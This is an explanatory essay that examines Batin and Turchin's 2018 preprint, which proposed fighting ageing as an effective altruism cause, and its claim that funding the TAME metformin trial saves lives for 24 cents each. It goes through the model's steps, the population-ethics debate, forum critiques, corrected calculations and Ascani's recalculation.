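# Batin and Turchin's case for fighting ageing as an effective altruism cause

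## The paper, its authors and the trial it wanted funded

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. In April 2018 four campaigners for longer human life proposed fighting ageing as a new cause for the movement. In *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018) argued that donors could save lives for about 24 cents each by funding a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that may slow ageing. By the paper's own measure, malaria bed nets, one of the movement's most cost-effective options, cost around $1,500 per life saved. If this difference were real, it would overturn the movement's priorities. Readers soon posted detailed and mostly sceptical replies to the preprint on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a related forum about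 rationality.

The preprint counts people as "saved" if they live long enough to reach radical life extension, meaning future technology that would let people live indefinitely. This differs from the usual sense, in which a bed net saves a child from dying of malaria. The authors' model has the technology arriving in 2100.

### The authors and the versions

Alexey Turchin, the first and corresponding author, listed two affiliations, Digital Immortality Now and the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, where he was vice president. Elena Milova was from the Life Extension Advocacy Foundation, which ran Lifespan.io, a crowdfunding site for research on ageing. Anastasia Egorova and Mikhail Batin were both from the Moscow foundation, and Batin was its president. The four did not say in the preprint who wrote which part.

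Batin, a former businessman and member of the regional parliament in Kostroma, founded the Moscow organisation in 2008, according to *Mikhail Batin*, a profile on Lifespan.io. In *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, an interview he gave at 50, he said social policy had led him to the subject, because people would still grow frail and die however well it worked. He regards the fight against malaria or road accidents as part of the same struggle, and ageing as the largest killer. His method is political because, he argues, scientists need money before they can show results, so public pressure has to come first. Effective altruists would normally want to see a calculation first, and the preprint includes one.

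Batin, Turchin and colleagues had already set out the larger plan behind the 2018 preprint in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), which describes how AI might lengthen lives at each stage of its development, from programs that search for useful drug combinations to a superintelligence that could bring the risk of death close to zero. If human-level AI came within two decades, they argued, most people alive would be able to use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely, and the slow work on drugs against ageing would be obsolete before it produced results. If it came only by the end of the century, most of them would die before it arrived unless other therapies kept them alive until then. The preprint assumes the later date and examines what cheap drugs could do in the meantime.

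A version of the preprint existed by the end of 2017. Batin and Turchin's AI paper, published in the journal *Informatica* on 27 December that year, cites it in the last entry of its bibliography as "Fighting aging as an effective altruism case: the model of impact". The entry lists a fifth author, David Denkenberger of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Version 0.902, dated 3 April 2018 and available on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, omits his name. It keeps a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily those of his institute, perhaps left over from the earlier draft.

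Turchin posted the abstract on the EA Forum on 15 April and asked for comments (Turchin (2018), in *[Draft] Fighting aging as an effective altruism cause*). The same request appeared on LessWrong. Under *[Draft] Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* Turchin answered critics at length, quoted a new section he had written in response to them and promised a revision within about two months. No journal version seems to have followed, so people have since been arguing over a working draft with unresolved inconsistencies. For example, the trial costs $60 million in the abstract and $65 million in the introduction.

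The authors also had their own organisations to promote. Besides the metformin trial, they recommended mouse experiments through Lifespan.io and patient-run trials through Open Longevity. Batin and Egorova co-founded Open Longevity, and Turchin later gave it as his affiliation in *No Theory for Old Man* (2023). In Fight Aging!'s *Mikhail Batin and the Open Longevity Project*, Batin's group proposed that patients start trials of existing drugs, take part in them under professional supervision and own the data. The preprint's disclaimer covers Milova's work for Lifespan.io and the two men's work for the Moscow foundation, and denies any commercial interest in the metformin trial, but it omits Open Longevity. None of this affects the 24-cent figure, since the metformin trial was other people's project.

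### How effective altruists compare causes

Effective altruists try to be neutral between causes, so they compare ageing with malaria or factory farming on the same terms. According to Turchin and colleagues, the movement had settled on three fields by 2018: global poverty and its associated diseases, animal suffering, and global risks, especially from AI. Advocates of a new cause have to show that a dollar does more good there. A commenter on *Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?*, a later post on the EA Forum, said such a case should cover the impact per dollar, the money already going into the field (its "neglectedness") and the lines of research that have had some success (its "tractability"). A few months after the preprint, Hourglass Magazine (2018) attempted this type of comparison for ageing research in general, comparing it with medical treatment and the control of infectious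 disease in poor countries.

The usual measure is the cost per life saved. Batin and Turchin took their figure of $1,500 for bed nets from a 2012 paper by Pulkki-Brännström and colleagues. One commenter on the EA Forum put the current estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, at $2,000. The abstract describes the metformin trial as 10,000 times cheaper than nets. Dividing $1,500 by the trial's 24 cents gives 6,250, so Batin and Turchin rounded up generously, though the difference hardly matters on this scale.

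Whether a figure is a first estimate or an expected value matters much more. Suppose that a vaccine trial costs $10 million and that the vaccine, if it works and everybody takes it, will prevent 100,000 deaths. A first estimate is $100 per life. Now suppose that the vaccine has a one in four chance of working and that only a fifth of the people who need it will get it. The expected number of deaths prevented falls to 5,000, and the cost per life rises to $2,000. The second figure is the right one to compare with the figure for bed nets, which people have already tested, bought and hung up, because it accounts for the chance that the vaccine fails and for the people it doesn't reach.

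The 24 cents is a first estimate. Turchin and colleagues call it a "simplified case" and write that they can indicate only the order of magnitude of most effects. Others had reached equally startling figures by similar means. The preprint cites Denkenberger, the former co-author, for the claim that preparing for global food crises could save a life for as little as 20 cents. It also cites a pseudonymous writer, Fluttershy, who had priced a year of life at about 6 cents if the money went to the SENS Foundation, which funds work on repairing the damage of ageing, and at about $3,000 if it went to cancer research. All these calculations divide a modest research cost by a benefit to a large part of humanity. The cost is fairly well known. Almost all the uncertainty is about the benefit, and a first estimate does not account for that uncertainty.

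### Ageing as a rising risk

The model describes ageing using mortality statistics. According to the Gompertz law, an adult's yearly risk of death rises exponentially with age. Batin and colleagues say it doubles every seven years, which is an increase of about 10 per cent a year. Actuaries add a constant for dangers that do not depend on age, making the risk at age x equal to c + a·e^(bx), where c is the constant, a sets the starting level and b, the rate of ageing, is about 0.1.

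Without the rising term people would live for millennia. Turchin and colleagues took the yearly risk of a ten-year-old white American girl, 0.000084, held it constant for life and reported a life expectancy of 5,925 years, against 81 in reality. (A constant risk gives an average life of one divided by that risk, which here is about 11,900 years. They seem to have lost a factor of two, but the point survives.)

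The same steep rise in risk limits how much a drug can lengthen life. If risk grows by 10 per cent a year, a drug that cuts it by 10 per cent at every age makes people statistically about one year younger and adds roughly a year to their lives. A 30 per cent cut adds only three or four years.

A geroprotector is a drug or other intervention that slows ageing itself rather than treating a single disease. Besides metformin, Batin and Turchin's candidates include aspirin, vitamin D, the blood-pressure drug enalapril, green tea and chilli peppers. They want the extra years to keep people alive until longevity escape velocity (LEV), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's term for the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year every year. They do not suggest that a geroprotector alone would make anyone immortal, and on these figures it would not. In reality some people would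 reach LEV before others, but the preprint uses a single date and counts everyone alive in 2100 as having reached it.

### Why metformin

Metformin appealed because it was closer than any other candidate to approval as a drug against ageing by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. It is not the most powerful candidate, and the authors call its effects on animal lifespans relatively minor, though consistent.

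Safety was a large part of this, because healthy people would take a geroprotector for decades, and side effects that a cancer patient accepts would be unacceptable in them. Doctors had long prescribed metformin to diabetics, so a trial could go straight to testing whether it works. Turchin and colleagues still worried about lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal build-up of acid in the blood. They also worried that beta-amyloid, a protein linked to dementia, might accumulate, though only some studies had found this. They told readers not to take the preprint as advice to start taking the drug.

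Studies of patients also hinted that metformin did more than control blood sugar. In some, diabetics taking it outlived people without diabetes. An article on the website of the book Juvenescence reports that diabetics on metformin seemed to get cancer 25 to 40 per cent less often than those on two other common drugs. These findings come from observing people whose doctors had chosen their treatment, and the authors agreed that only a randomised trial could settle the question.

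The drug is also cheap, at 2 cents a pill or about $500 for a lifetime's supply, so it could in principle reach billions of people. But no company has a reason to test it, because the patent has expired and any rival could sell the same pill once somebody else had paid to prove it worked. Turchin and colleagues describe this as a market failure, and contrast it with the roughly $200 billion a year that they say customers spend on unproven anti-ageing products. If the proof would benefit the public but no particular seller, philanthropists are natural funders for the trial.

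Some people who shared the goal would have tested different treatments. Fight Aging!, a blog that favours repairing the damage of ageing, welcomed Open Longevity's plan for public trials but thought little of its first choices, drugs that imitate calorie restriction and a mixture of existing heart drugs. It preferred compounds that clear out senescent cells, the worn-out cells that accumulate in old tissue. A similar objection applies to metformin, which is safe and familiar but has a small expected effect.

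### The TAME trial

Batin and Turchin wanted funding for Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), a trial led by the ageing researcher Nir Barzilai. As planned around 2017, it would follow about 3,000 older people without diabetes for six years, at a cost of $65 million. The organisers had about half the money that year and had not begun the trial.

Hardly any of the budget was for the drug. Turchin and colleagues put the pills at $15,000, which looks too low. At 2 cents each, one pill a day for 3,000 people over six years would come to about $131,000. Even that higher figure is a fifth of one per cent of the total, and the rest pays for running the study. They hoped that crowdfunding might supply the money but conceded that this would be very difficult. The largest gifts to the SENS Foundation, the best-known charity in the field, had been between $1 million and $3 million.

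TAME's organisers planned to count how often participants developed any of several age-related diseases. They reasoned that a drug that delays many of these diseases at once probably acts on the ageing they have in common, whereas a drug that delays only one may just be treating that disease. Counting diseases also gives an answer sooner than counting deaths would, because illnesses come earlier and more often. But it does not directly measure how much longer people live, which the 24-cent figure depends on.

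A combined measure also offered a way round a regulatory obstacle. The FDA approves drugs for recognised conditions, and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases did not include ageing. Companies therefore had little reason to develop a geroprotector, because they would have had no approved use to sell it for. De Grey (2019), in *TAME Metformin Trial*, observed that the trial's endpoint was in effect a working definition of ageing, which the FDA had roughly accepted and later trials could reuse.

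Barzilai was open about this purpose. He expected two or three more years of healthy life from metformin at best, and told the *New York Times* that "the next generation of drugs will be much more potent". Turchin and colleagues call TAME an icebreaker, a first trial that opens the way for others. They also point to a smaller study of metformin and ageing, MILES (Metformin in Longevity Study), which by their account the FDA had allowed in 2015. It lasted only weeks for each participant and could prove little, but they valued it as a precedent because American law is built on precedents. That analogy is loose, since the FDA is not a court and judges each drug on its own data. The practical argument for a precedent is stronger, because once the agency has accepted one way of measuring ageing, the next applicant need not invent another. Turchin and colleagues expected TAME to speed up the field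 even if metformin failed, though they put no number on that benefit when they calculated the cost of a life.

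## The authors' argument and how they reach 24 cents per life

The figure of 24 cents per life depends on a moral argument as well as arithmetic. To count a person who lives until 2100 as a life saved, a reader has to accept that ageing causes most deaths, that death is a very great loss, and that people who reach radical life extension gain far more than a few years.

### Why count survivors

The figures on causes of death are the firmest part of the case. According to Turchin and colleagues, heart and circulatory diseases kill 17.5 million people a year, cancers 8.2 million, respiratory diseases 4 million and diabetes 1.5 million. All of these become much more common with age, as do deaths from influenza, falls and even car accidents. Kuruc and Manley broadly agree in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*. Age is by far the greatest risk factor for nearly all the main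 fatal diseases, and they argue that ageing causes most deaths even in the least developed regions.

The preprint's claim that ageing is also the main cause of suffering is shakier. Batin and Turchin compare the 901 million people aged 60 or over in 2015 with the 795 million who were hungry, which treats everyone in the older group as suffering from age. A commenter on the EA Forum recalled reading that older people do not report being less happy. Turchin pointed to a passage in the preprint where he and Batin concede that in some surveys satisfaction dips in middle age and then recovers, but prefer a study in which quality of life peaks at 18. The 24 cents figure does not depend on this claim, since the model counts lives regardless of how happy they are.

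To show how bad death is, Batin and Turchin start from preference utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is good if it satisfies people's preferences. When people die, they stop getting whatever they want, whether money, fame or pleasure. The preprint's example is an investor who measures success in dollar-years, the money he owns multiplied by the time he owns it. If he could otherwise have lived forever, he loses an infinite number of dollar-years by dying, unless he discounts the future.

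They also try to measure the loss. A review of 42 studies found that people would pay $100,000 to $400,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, at a time when the median American household earned $37,000. The authors conclude, "with only a slight stretch", that the typical American fears death ten times more than poverty. This is more than a slight stretch, because economists often infer such values from choices about small risks, like the extra pay people want for a slightly more dangerous job. Kuruc and Manley point out that extrapolating from these choices to certain death is contentious.

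Kuruc and Manley have a better argument for readers who feel that 80 years is enough. If humans had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer, the decline we now see at 70 would begin at 90. Nobody in that world would propose bringing the decline forward by 20 years to make life more meaningful. If a new virus threatened to do that, people would try very hard to find a cure. So we probably accept the present lifespan in large part because we are used to it.

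The authors count survivors, rather than the QALYs health economists normally use, because they expect technology to progress. If medicine stood still, three years in perfect health might well be better than ten in poor health. But if a technology is coming that will restore health and extend life indefinitely, the ten years are better, because they give a person a better chance of being alive when it arrives. In the preprint, they assume that each survivor gains 1,000 years and that each of those years is ten times better than a year now. Life after 2100 would then be worth about 100 times as much as the life before it.

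The same reasoning applies to a child saved by a bed net, although the preprint does not mention this. Under the model's assumptions, half the children born in 2020 will live until 2100. A net that saves a child for $1,500 therefore costs about $3,000 per person who survives to 2100, and the measure does not count the decades of ordinary life the child gains. Counting survivors instead of lives saved merely doubles metformin's advantage over nets, and nearly all of that advantage comes from the number of people one trial might help.

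### The people who would not be born

Longer lives might leave room for fewer people. If resources are limited, someone who lives an extra century uses food, housing and energy that could have supported a child who is never born.

Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, turns this into an argument that life extension is immoral. He values a world by adding up G(f) for everyone who ever lives in it, where f is the welfare in a person's whole life and G is a function that rises more and more slowly. This makes a given amount of welfare count for more in a life that has little of it. He also assumes that the universe can support only a finite amount of life. Suppose that 160 good years are available and that G is the square root. One person who lives for 160 years contributes about 12.6, while two who live for 80 years contribute 17.9 between them, so the two shorter lives are better. (Four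 lives of 40 years are better still. Lewis accepts that the best lifespan is plausibly shorter than our present one, which many readers will take as a reason to reject one of his premises.)

The preprint answers the objection in one sentence, claiming that an infinite universe in which everything is possible "kills" it. A commenter under *[Draft] Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* could not see the argument and asked why we should fight ageing if everything possible exists anyway. Turchin replied that a person who is not born here will be born somewhere else, and cited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on infinite universes.

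Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) does not help his argument. Bostrom explains that a universe with infinitely many happy and unhappy people already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, so the finite amount we can add or subtract leaves the total unchanged. Theories that add up value then seem to imply that no act matters, which Bostrom treats as a threat to those theories. If an infinite universe cancels the loss of an unborn child, it also cancels the gain from 250 million extra survivors.

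Philosophers have tried to repair such theories, but the objection applies to the repaired versions too. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, on many of these versions, if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. A child not being born then counts as a loss again.

Turchin offered other replies as the exchange went on. He said that we should look after existing people first, and possible people and animals later. This is a person-affecting view, which gives priority to people who will exist whatever we choose. It does answer the objection, but at a price, as Lewis shows with three possible worlds:

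- World 1 contains Ann with a welfare of 2 and Bob with 1.
- World 2 contains Bob with 2 and Carol with 1.
- World 3 contains Carol with 2 and Ann with 1.

If we count only the person who exists in both of the worlds being compared, world 2 is better than world 1 because Bob gains, and world 3 is better than world 2 because Carol gains. But world 1 is better than world 3 because Ann gains, so the ranking is circular. Many philosophers hold person-affecting views despite such problems, but the preprint would have to defend one and does not.

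Turchin also argued that if humanity spreads into space, vastly more people will be born later, in a world without ageing, and will make up for the births lost now. The commenter objected that this is bad counterfactual reasoning, which seems right. If those people will be born whether or not anyone takes metformin, they cannot compensate for a loss that metformin causes. Turchin put this reply in a new section of the draft and later added a "grandmother effect", in which healthy grandparents help with childcare and so encourage their children to have larger families. The grandmother effect is at least relevant to whether longer lives would reduce births.

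Others have answered that question better. In *Aging research and population ethics*, Emanuele Ascani observes that people have fewer children as they grow richer, so a lack of resources isn't what limits births today. He thinks longer lives might raise births by giving people more time to have children. Kuruc and Manley think that delaying ageing gives more years to the same number of people. They cite United Nations projections in which the world's population peaks in 2086 and then declines. If everyone gained 20 healthy years from 2050, the peak would come around 2100 instead. On this view hardly anyone is displaced, and the added years count as a gain under most theories of population ethics, including those in which creating new people has no value.

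This answer works well for the one to three years that metformin might add, but less well for the 1,000 years that are supposed to follow 2100, which account for nearly all of the claimed value. By then, resources might be so scarce that long lives displace new ones, and Kuruc and Manley concede that people who choose not to age may have to compensate for the burden they place on others.

### The model, step by step

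The calculation itself is short. With 2100 as the single date of escape from ageing, Turchin and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Five billion people are born in 2020 and take metformin from early in life. Without it their life expectancy would be 80 years, so half of them, 2.5 billion, would live until 2100. Another 7.5 billion people, whom the drug does not affect, bring the population in 2100 to 10 billion.
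2. Metformin adds one year to life expectancy, a figure the authors take from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern.
3. By the Gompertz law, one added year is equivalent to 10 per cent lower mortality.
4. The authors then take 10 per cent lower mortality to mean 10 per cent more survivors. A tenth of 2.5 billion is 250 million.
5. The trial costs $60 million, and $60 million divided by 250 million is $0.24.

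Step 4 is wrong. To live until 2100 a person has to get through every year until then, and someone whom the drug saves at 65 may still die at 75. If the risk of death falls by 10 per cent at every age, the chance of surviving rises from 0.5 to 0.5 raised to the power 0.9, which is 0.536. The extra survivors are then 3.6 per cent of five billion people, or 179 million, and the cost is 34 cents each. (This correction and the ones below are not in the preprint.)

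Commenters also objected to step 1, since five billion people will not be born in a single year. Turchin replied that he had "deliberately oversimplified" and that these births would be spread over the century. The simplification makes little difference to the result. Kuruc and Manley give a rule of thumb that when lifespans rise by some percentage, the population eventually rises by about the same percentage. Adding one year to a lifespan of 80 is a rise of 1.25 per cent, which in a population of 10 billion means 125 million more people. If everybody took the drug, the trial would cost 48 cents per survivor, twice the published figure.

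The preprint is also inconsistent about how many years metformin adds. The abstract gives three years and 250 million survivors, but the model's figure of 250 million is based on one year. In the same model, three years would save 750 million people, at 8 cents each. The authors also assume that each year's delay in starting the trial loses one eightieth of the benefit. They put this loss at 3.12 million lives, then a few lines later at "almost 10 million". One eightieth of 750 million is 9.4 million, so they probably cut the gain from three years to one and did not update some of the figures that depended on it.

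| Calculation | Extra survivors | Trial cost per survivor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published, one added year | 250 million | $0.24 |
| Survival worked out correctly | 179 million | $0.34 |
| One added year, births spread out | 125 million | $0.48 |
| Three added years, by the published rule | 750 million | $0.08 |
| Trial starts one year earlier | 3.12 million | $19 |

Most of these mistakes don't matter, because the claimed advantage over bed nets is several thousandfold, and an error by a factor of two or three would still leave it very large.

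The last row matters more because Batin and Turchin reach 24 cents by crediting a donor with the whole benefit of metformin, as if nobody would otherwise have tested it. But TAME's organisers already had about half their money, so a donation might only have brought the trial forward. If $60 million brought it forward by one year, the cost would be $19 per life using the authors' own figure for delay, about 80 times the headline cost.

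Even $19 is probably too low. The rule of one eightieth treats every year on metformin as equally useful, but the people in the model were all born in 2020 and would miss a year of the drug in childhood, when they have almost no risk of death. The rule makes more sense if metformin slows lasting damage that builds up from an early age.

The model also leaves out the chance that metformin fails, the people who would not take it and the price of the pills. Turchin and colleagues argue that the true cost of the pills to patients could be negative. If the drug delays $100,000 of medical bills by three years, an insurer earning 2 per cent interest gains $6,000. A lifetime's supply costs $500, so the insurer could afford to give the drug away. This might persuade an American insurer, but the argument is weak for countries where people never run up such large bills.

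### Mouse studies and trials run by patients

Besides the metformin trial, Batin and Turchin recommend two cheaper ways of finding treatments, but they don't estimate the cost per life of either. One is to crowdfund experiments on mice through Lifespan.io. A mouse experiment costs roughly a dollar per mouse per day, about a thousandth of the cost of the same experiment on humans. Researchers could test every existing drug for its effect on lifespan, or run a "mouse clinic" that keeps adjusting each animal's mixture of drugs to keep it alive as long as possible. Batin and Turchin also suggest freezing and reviving mice, and transplanting the heads of old mice onto young clones.

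Batin and Turchin say that more than 90 per cent of results in mice do not carry over directly to humans. They estimate that gaining useful knowledge would take between 100 and 1,000 experiments, followed by tests on larger animals. Lifespan.io had funded six projects in two years, with goals of roughly $20,000 to $50,000, and every campaign had met its target. At those prices the whole programme would cost between $2 million and $50 million, which is less than the cost of TAME. But at three projects a year, even 100 experiments would take 33 years. Batin and Turchin recognise that the size of the community limits the number of campaigns, and they ask for donations to help the site reach more people. Many effective altruists count animal suffering among the world's main problems, but Batin and Turchin mention animal welfare chiefly as a reason why some experiments have not gone ahead.

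The other route is for patients to run trials themselves through Open Longevity. Volunteers would pay for their own tests, take treatments already known to be fairly safe and publish everything, including failed experiments. The organisers would track a panel of blood tests that they regard as measures of ageing, so that they would not have to wait decades for deaths. The preprint's political model is the AIDS activism of the 1980s, when patients pressed the American drug regulator to speed up research.

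Open Longevity tried this in Montenegro in 2017, at a two-week "Longevity School" with lectures, exercise and a calorie-restricted diet. Participants paid for their flights, accommodation and the blood tests they took before and after. One of them lent the venue, and the organisers' work cost $10,000. Turchin and colleagues report that most participants achieved "significant improvement" in their health indicators, but they don't give the number of people or the size of the changes.

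The organisers used people who had taken the tests but not followed the diet as a control group. This is a poor comparison because participants chose their own group. Those who keep to a strict diet may well be healthier or more determined than those who don't, and may also have exercised harder or slept better during the fortnight. Everyone also knew which group they were in. Assigning people to the diet at random would have dealt with most of these problems at almost no cost. Even a well-run two-week trial could show only that blood test results had changed, not that anyone would live longer.

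The pilot does show that people will pay to take part in such a trial. The authors add that several more schools followed. This is all their own account, and some of them had a stake in the projects. Batin sounds less hopeful about cheap remedies in a later interview, *Building Support for the War Against Aging*. He still wants patients to start trials, but says that ageing has no simple solution and that 30 per cent gains in mouse lifespan do not carry over to people.

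### Ageing and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists regard reducing such risks as the most important cause, and Batin and Turchin do not dispute this. They write in their abstract that work on ageing should not replace work on existential risk, because the two are complementary. Both aim to prevent death, whether of individuals or of civilisation.

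The authors argue that fighting ageing and preventing global catastrophes help each other, and they give several reasons. People who expect to live longer have more to lose from a future catastrophe. Ageing dictators might spend money on longevity research that would otherwise go to war. Researchers working to make AI safe are also getting older. In the preprint, the authors give the age of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, as 38 and Bostrom's as 45, and put the peak of physicists' productivity at 48. If making AI safe takes decades, drugs that slow the ageing of the brain could keep such people productive for longer. This reason is the most specific, though a drug that adds a year or so to life would not add much to a career.

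People who live until 2100 benefit only if civilisation also survives, so anything that lowers the risk of a catastrophe before then makes fighting ageing more valuable.

The authors also consider whether the two causes could conflict. Gene therapies use engineered viruses to carry new genes into cells, so research on ageing might spread a skill that terrorists or careless amateurs could misuse. They reply that metformin and similar drugs carry no such danger, and that professional laboratories could keep the risk from gene therapy very small. The first point is convincing, but the second depends on the work staying in those laboratories, and the preprint mentions Liz Parrish, who injected herself with a gene therapy outside them.

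Even if the causes help each other, a donor still has to decide where the next dollar goes. To show how much harm delay can do, Batin and Turchin cite *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates how many future lives humanity loses for every second it postpones settling the stars. But Bostrom went on to argue that safety matters far more than speed if the aim is to maximise total welfare. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, so a donor with that aim should put existential risk first.

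Bostrom reached a different answer for people who hold a person-affecting view. They must also consider whether people alive today will survive long enough to enjoy the future, so they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people are dying of old age. Turchin took this kind of view when he told his critics that existing people come first. The case for funding ageing research ahead of work on existential risk is much stronger for donors who agree with him.

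## The objections and the attempts to recalculate

Correcting the arithmetic changes the estimated cost of saving a life by a factor of two or three. The preprint's first readers were more troubled by its assumptions, which could change the estimate by a factor of thousands. One commenter under *[Draft] Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* described eight problems and guessed, using mental arithmetic, that the estimate was several thousand times too favourable. Saving a life would then cost around $1,000, and the metformin trial would be about as cost-effective as bed nets.

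### Failure and take-up

Turchin and colleagues made no allowance for failure. The same commenter pointed out that about 90 per cent of drugs entering the first phase of human trials are never approved, and wanted to multiply the cost by ten. Turchin replied that metformin had already passed all three phases for other conditions. Those trials are good evidence about the drug's safety, but they don't show whether it slows ageing.

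Another commenter suggested a milder discount of about a half. On LessWrong, Turchin agreed to add a probability of success of "something like 0.5", but insisted that even a failed trial would open the way for other trials. His questioner thought this optimistic, since drugs usually do worse in trials than earlier correlations suggest, and also believed that the FDA requires two trials. Turchin offered the short MILES study as the second.

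The correlation between taking metformin and living longer may not show that the drug extends life. Turchin asked how diabetics on metformin could outlive people without diabetes unless the drug worked. A commenter explained that doctors may move the sickest diabetics to other drugs. Those still on metformin would then be the healthier diabetics, who might outlive the average person even if the drug had no effect on lifespan.

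The assumption that half the world would take metformin met even more disbelief. "That's more than perhaps any medication in history", the commenter with the eight objections wrote, adding that only a small minority take vitamin D despite its supposed benefits. Turchin replied that the pills cost 2 cents a day in India and that marketing had solved the same problem for vitamins. He cited the world market for vitamin C, about $1 billion a year. At 2 cents a day, $1 billion would buy metformin for 137 million people, less than 3 per cent of the five billion in the model.

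He also suggested adding life-extending substances to food, as producers add iodine to salt. But in the preprint he and his colleagues rule this out for metformin because of the need to check for side effects, and they concede that most people would not take a supplement. They instead propose an AI-run programme whose members would take a compulsory daily pill and have a daily test, perhaps of their urine in a "smart house" bathroom. Such a programme seems unlikely to attract five billion people.

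Turchin promised that the next version would include an equation to deal with all this. His first attempt added and subtracted the costs and benefits, and a commenter pointed out that calculating a cost per life requires division.

Allowing for failure and low take-up greatly raises the estimated cost per life. If the trial has a 10 per cent chance of success, the cost rises from $0.24 to $2.40. If 1.3 per cent of people take the drug instead of half, that figure is multiplied by 38, giving about $92. This is still about a sixteenth of the $1,500 per life for bed nets. But if the donation only brings the trial forward by a year, the cost starts at $19, and the same two adjustments raise it to about $7,400. Bed nets cost about $3,000 per child who survives to 2100, so they are the better buy on those assumptions.

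### Who pays for the pills

One commenter multiplied two cents a day by 365 days, 80 years and 5 billion people, and got about $3 trillion. Divided among 250 million survivors, that is roughly $12,000 each, nearly 50,000 times the headline figure and far more than the best global poverty charities spend to save a life.

Turchin looked for a lower price and found metformin powder on Alibaba, a Chinese trading site, at $5 a kilogram, which would cut the cost of a lifetime's supply to about $50. The commenter replied that somebody still has to turn the powder into pills, pack them and ship them, and that nobody in the discussion had found pills for less than 2 cents. When Turchin repeated the preprint's argument about insurers, a commenter pointed out that medical bills are much lower in the developing world. Turchin expected those markets to have developed by the time metformin reached them,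 perhaps around 2040.

His best reply was that he was asking charities to fund a trial, not to buy metformin for anyone. A trial produces knowledge, which donors pay for once and everybody can use. The pills benefit the people who take them, and many of those people, or their insurers, could pay. By the commenter's figures, a lifetime's supply costs $584. If it adds a year of life, that would be a bargain for a rich country's health service. Britain's funds treatments costing up to about $50,000 per QALY, according to Hourglass Magazine.

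So the $3 trillion counts against the trial only to the extent that buyers would otherwise have spent it better. A health service probably wouldn't have, but a poor family might, since food or ordinary medical care could do more for their survival than metformin. The commenter who did the calculation accepted that funding the trial could still be cost-effective, but wanted the paper to mention the $12,000 alongside the 24 cents.

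### The year 2100 and the optimizer's curse

One commenter could find only one piece of support for the date of 2100, a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would match people at every activity by 2062. Turchin answered that 2062 was only a median, and that he had chosen 2100 as a very conservative date by which AI or some other powerful technology would almost surely have arrived. The commenter was not convinced that human-level AI would quickly lead to life extension unless AI then improved very fast, and thought the paper should state that assumption explicitly.

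Assuming a late date for radical life extension is conservative about technology, but it increases the estimated benefit of metformin. If radical life extension came in 2050, there would be fewer old people for the drug to save, and they would have taken it for a couple of decades at most. The paper's model has people taking metformin from 2020, although Turchin thought that the trial and adoption would need at least ten years.

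The last of the eight objections was the optimizer's curse. When people compare many causes using rough calculations, the cause with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated, because errors in its favour help put it on top. The rougher the calculation, the more we should discount its result.

Suppose, for illustration, that most causes are within a factor of ten of bed nets and that a calculation like this one is typically off by a factor of 100. If we treat these as standard deviations of one and two powers of ten, Bayes's theorem gives the calculation a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²), or one fifth. The claimed advantage of 6,250 times is 3.8 powers of ten, and a fifth of that is 0.76, so our best guess should be that the trial is about six times as good as nets. If the typical error were only a factor of ten, the weight would be one half and the best guess about 80 times.

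Turchin added a paragraph on the curse to his draft. He accepted that the estimate was probably too high but said there was a margin of around four orders of magnitude. That margin comes from the same rough calculation, so it offers little protection against errors in it. The commenter complained that he was copying readers' remarks into the paper without working to improve the argument.

### Ascani's recalculation

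Emanuele Ascani, who later wrote several posts on ageing research, tried to recalculate Turchin's figure on the EA Forum in 2018. He thought that Turchin's central idea was right but that the figure was probably wrong by many orders of magnitude, because Turchin had not applied the necessary discounts.

Ascani began with a neat simplification. If a drug adds one year to everybody's life, the people it saves are those who would have died in the last year before LEV. He therefore needed only the number of people who die of ageing in a year, and could drop the five billion births in 2020. His formula for the cost per life was

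H / (A × B × C × D × E × F + G × C)

where the first term in the brackets counts people saved by metformin itself and the second counts those saved because LEV arrives sooner. He chose the values as follows.

- **A, years of life added: 1.** His main source was a study by Bannister and colleagues, in which 14.4 of every 1,000 diabetics on metformin died each year, against 15.2 of every 1,000 people without diabetes. (By the Gompertz law a gap of 5 per cent is worth about half a year, though the study's adjusted figures favoured metformin more strongly.)
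- **B, statistical power: 10, 47 or 84 per cent.** These are his worst, average and best cases for the chance that the trial detects an effect.
- **C, deaths from ageing in a year: 65, 88 or 98 million.** The three values correspond to LEV in 2030, 2065 and 2100. He multiplied the number of births in the generation that would be dying by 70 per cent, the share of deaths now due to ageing.
- **D, extra people taking metformin: 0.13, 1.3 or 2.5 per cent of the world.** He reasoned from the 76 per cent of Americans who take supplements and the 21 per cent of those who take them for healthy ageing, and assumed that only richer countries would follow.
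- **E, the share of metformin's benefit that better therapies don't make redundant before LEV: 50 per cent.** He admitted that this was little more than a guess.
- **F, the chance that the American government won't pay for the trial: 82 per cent.** About 18 per cent of applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, succeed.
- **G, years by which the trial brings LEV forward: 3.6.**
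- **H, money still needed: $37.5 million,** half of a budget that had grown to $75 million.

| | Worst case | Average case | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved by metformin itself | 3,500 | 220,000 | 844,000 |
| Lives saved by earlier LEV | 234 million | 317 million | 353 million |
| Cost per life, metformin alone | $10,824 | $170 | $44 |
| Cost per life, with the icebreaker effect | $0.16 | $0.12 | $0.11 |

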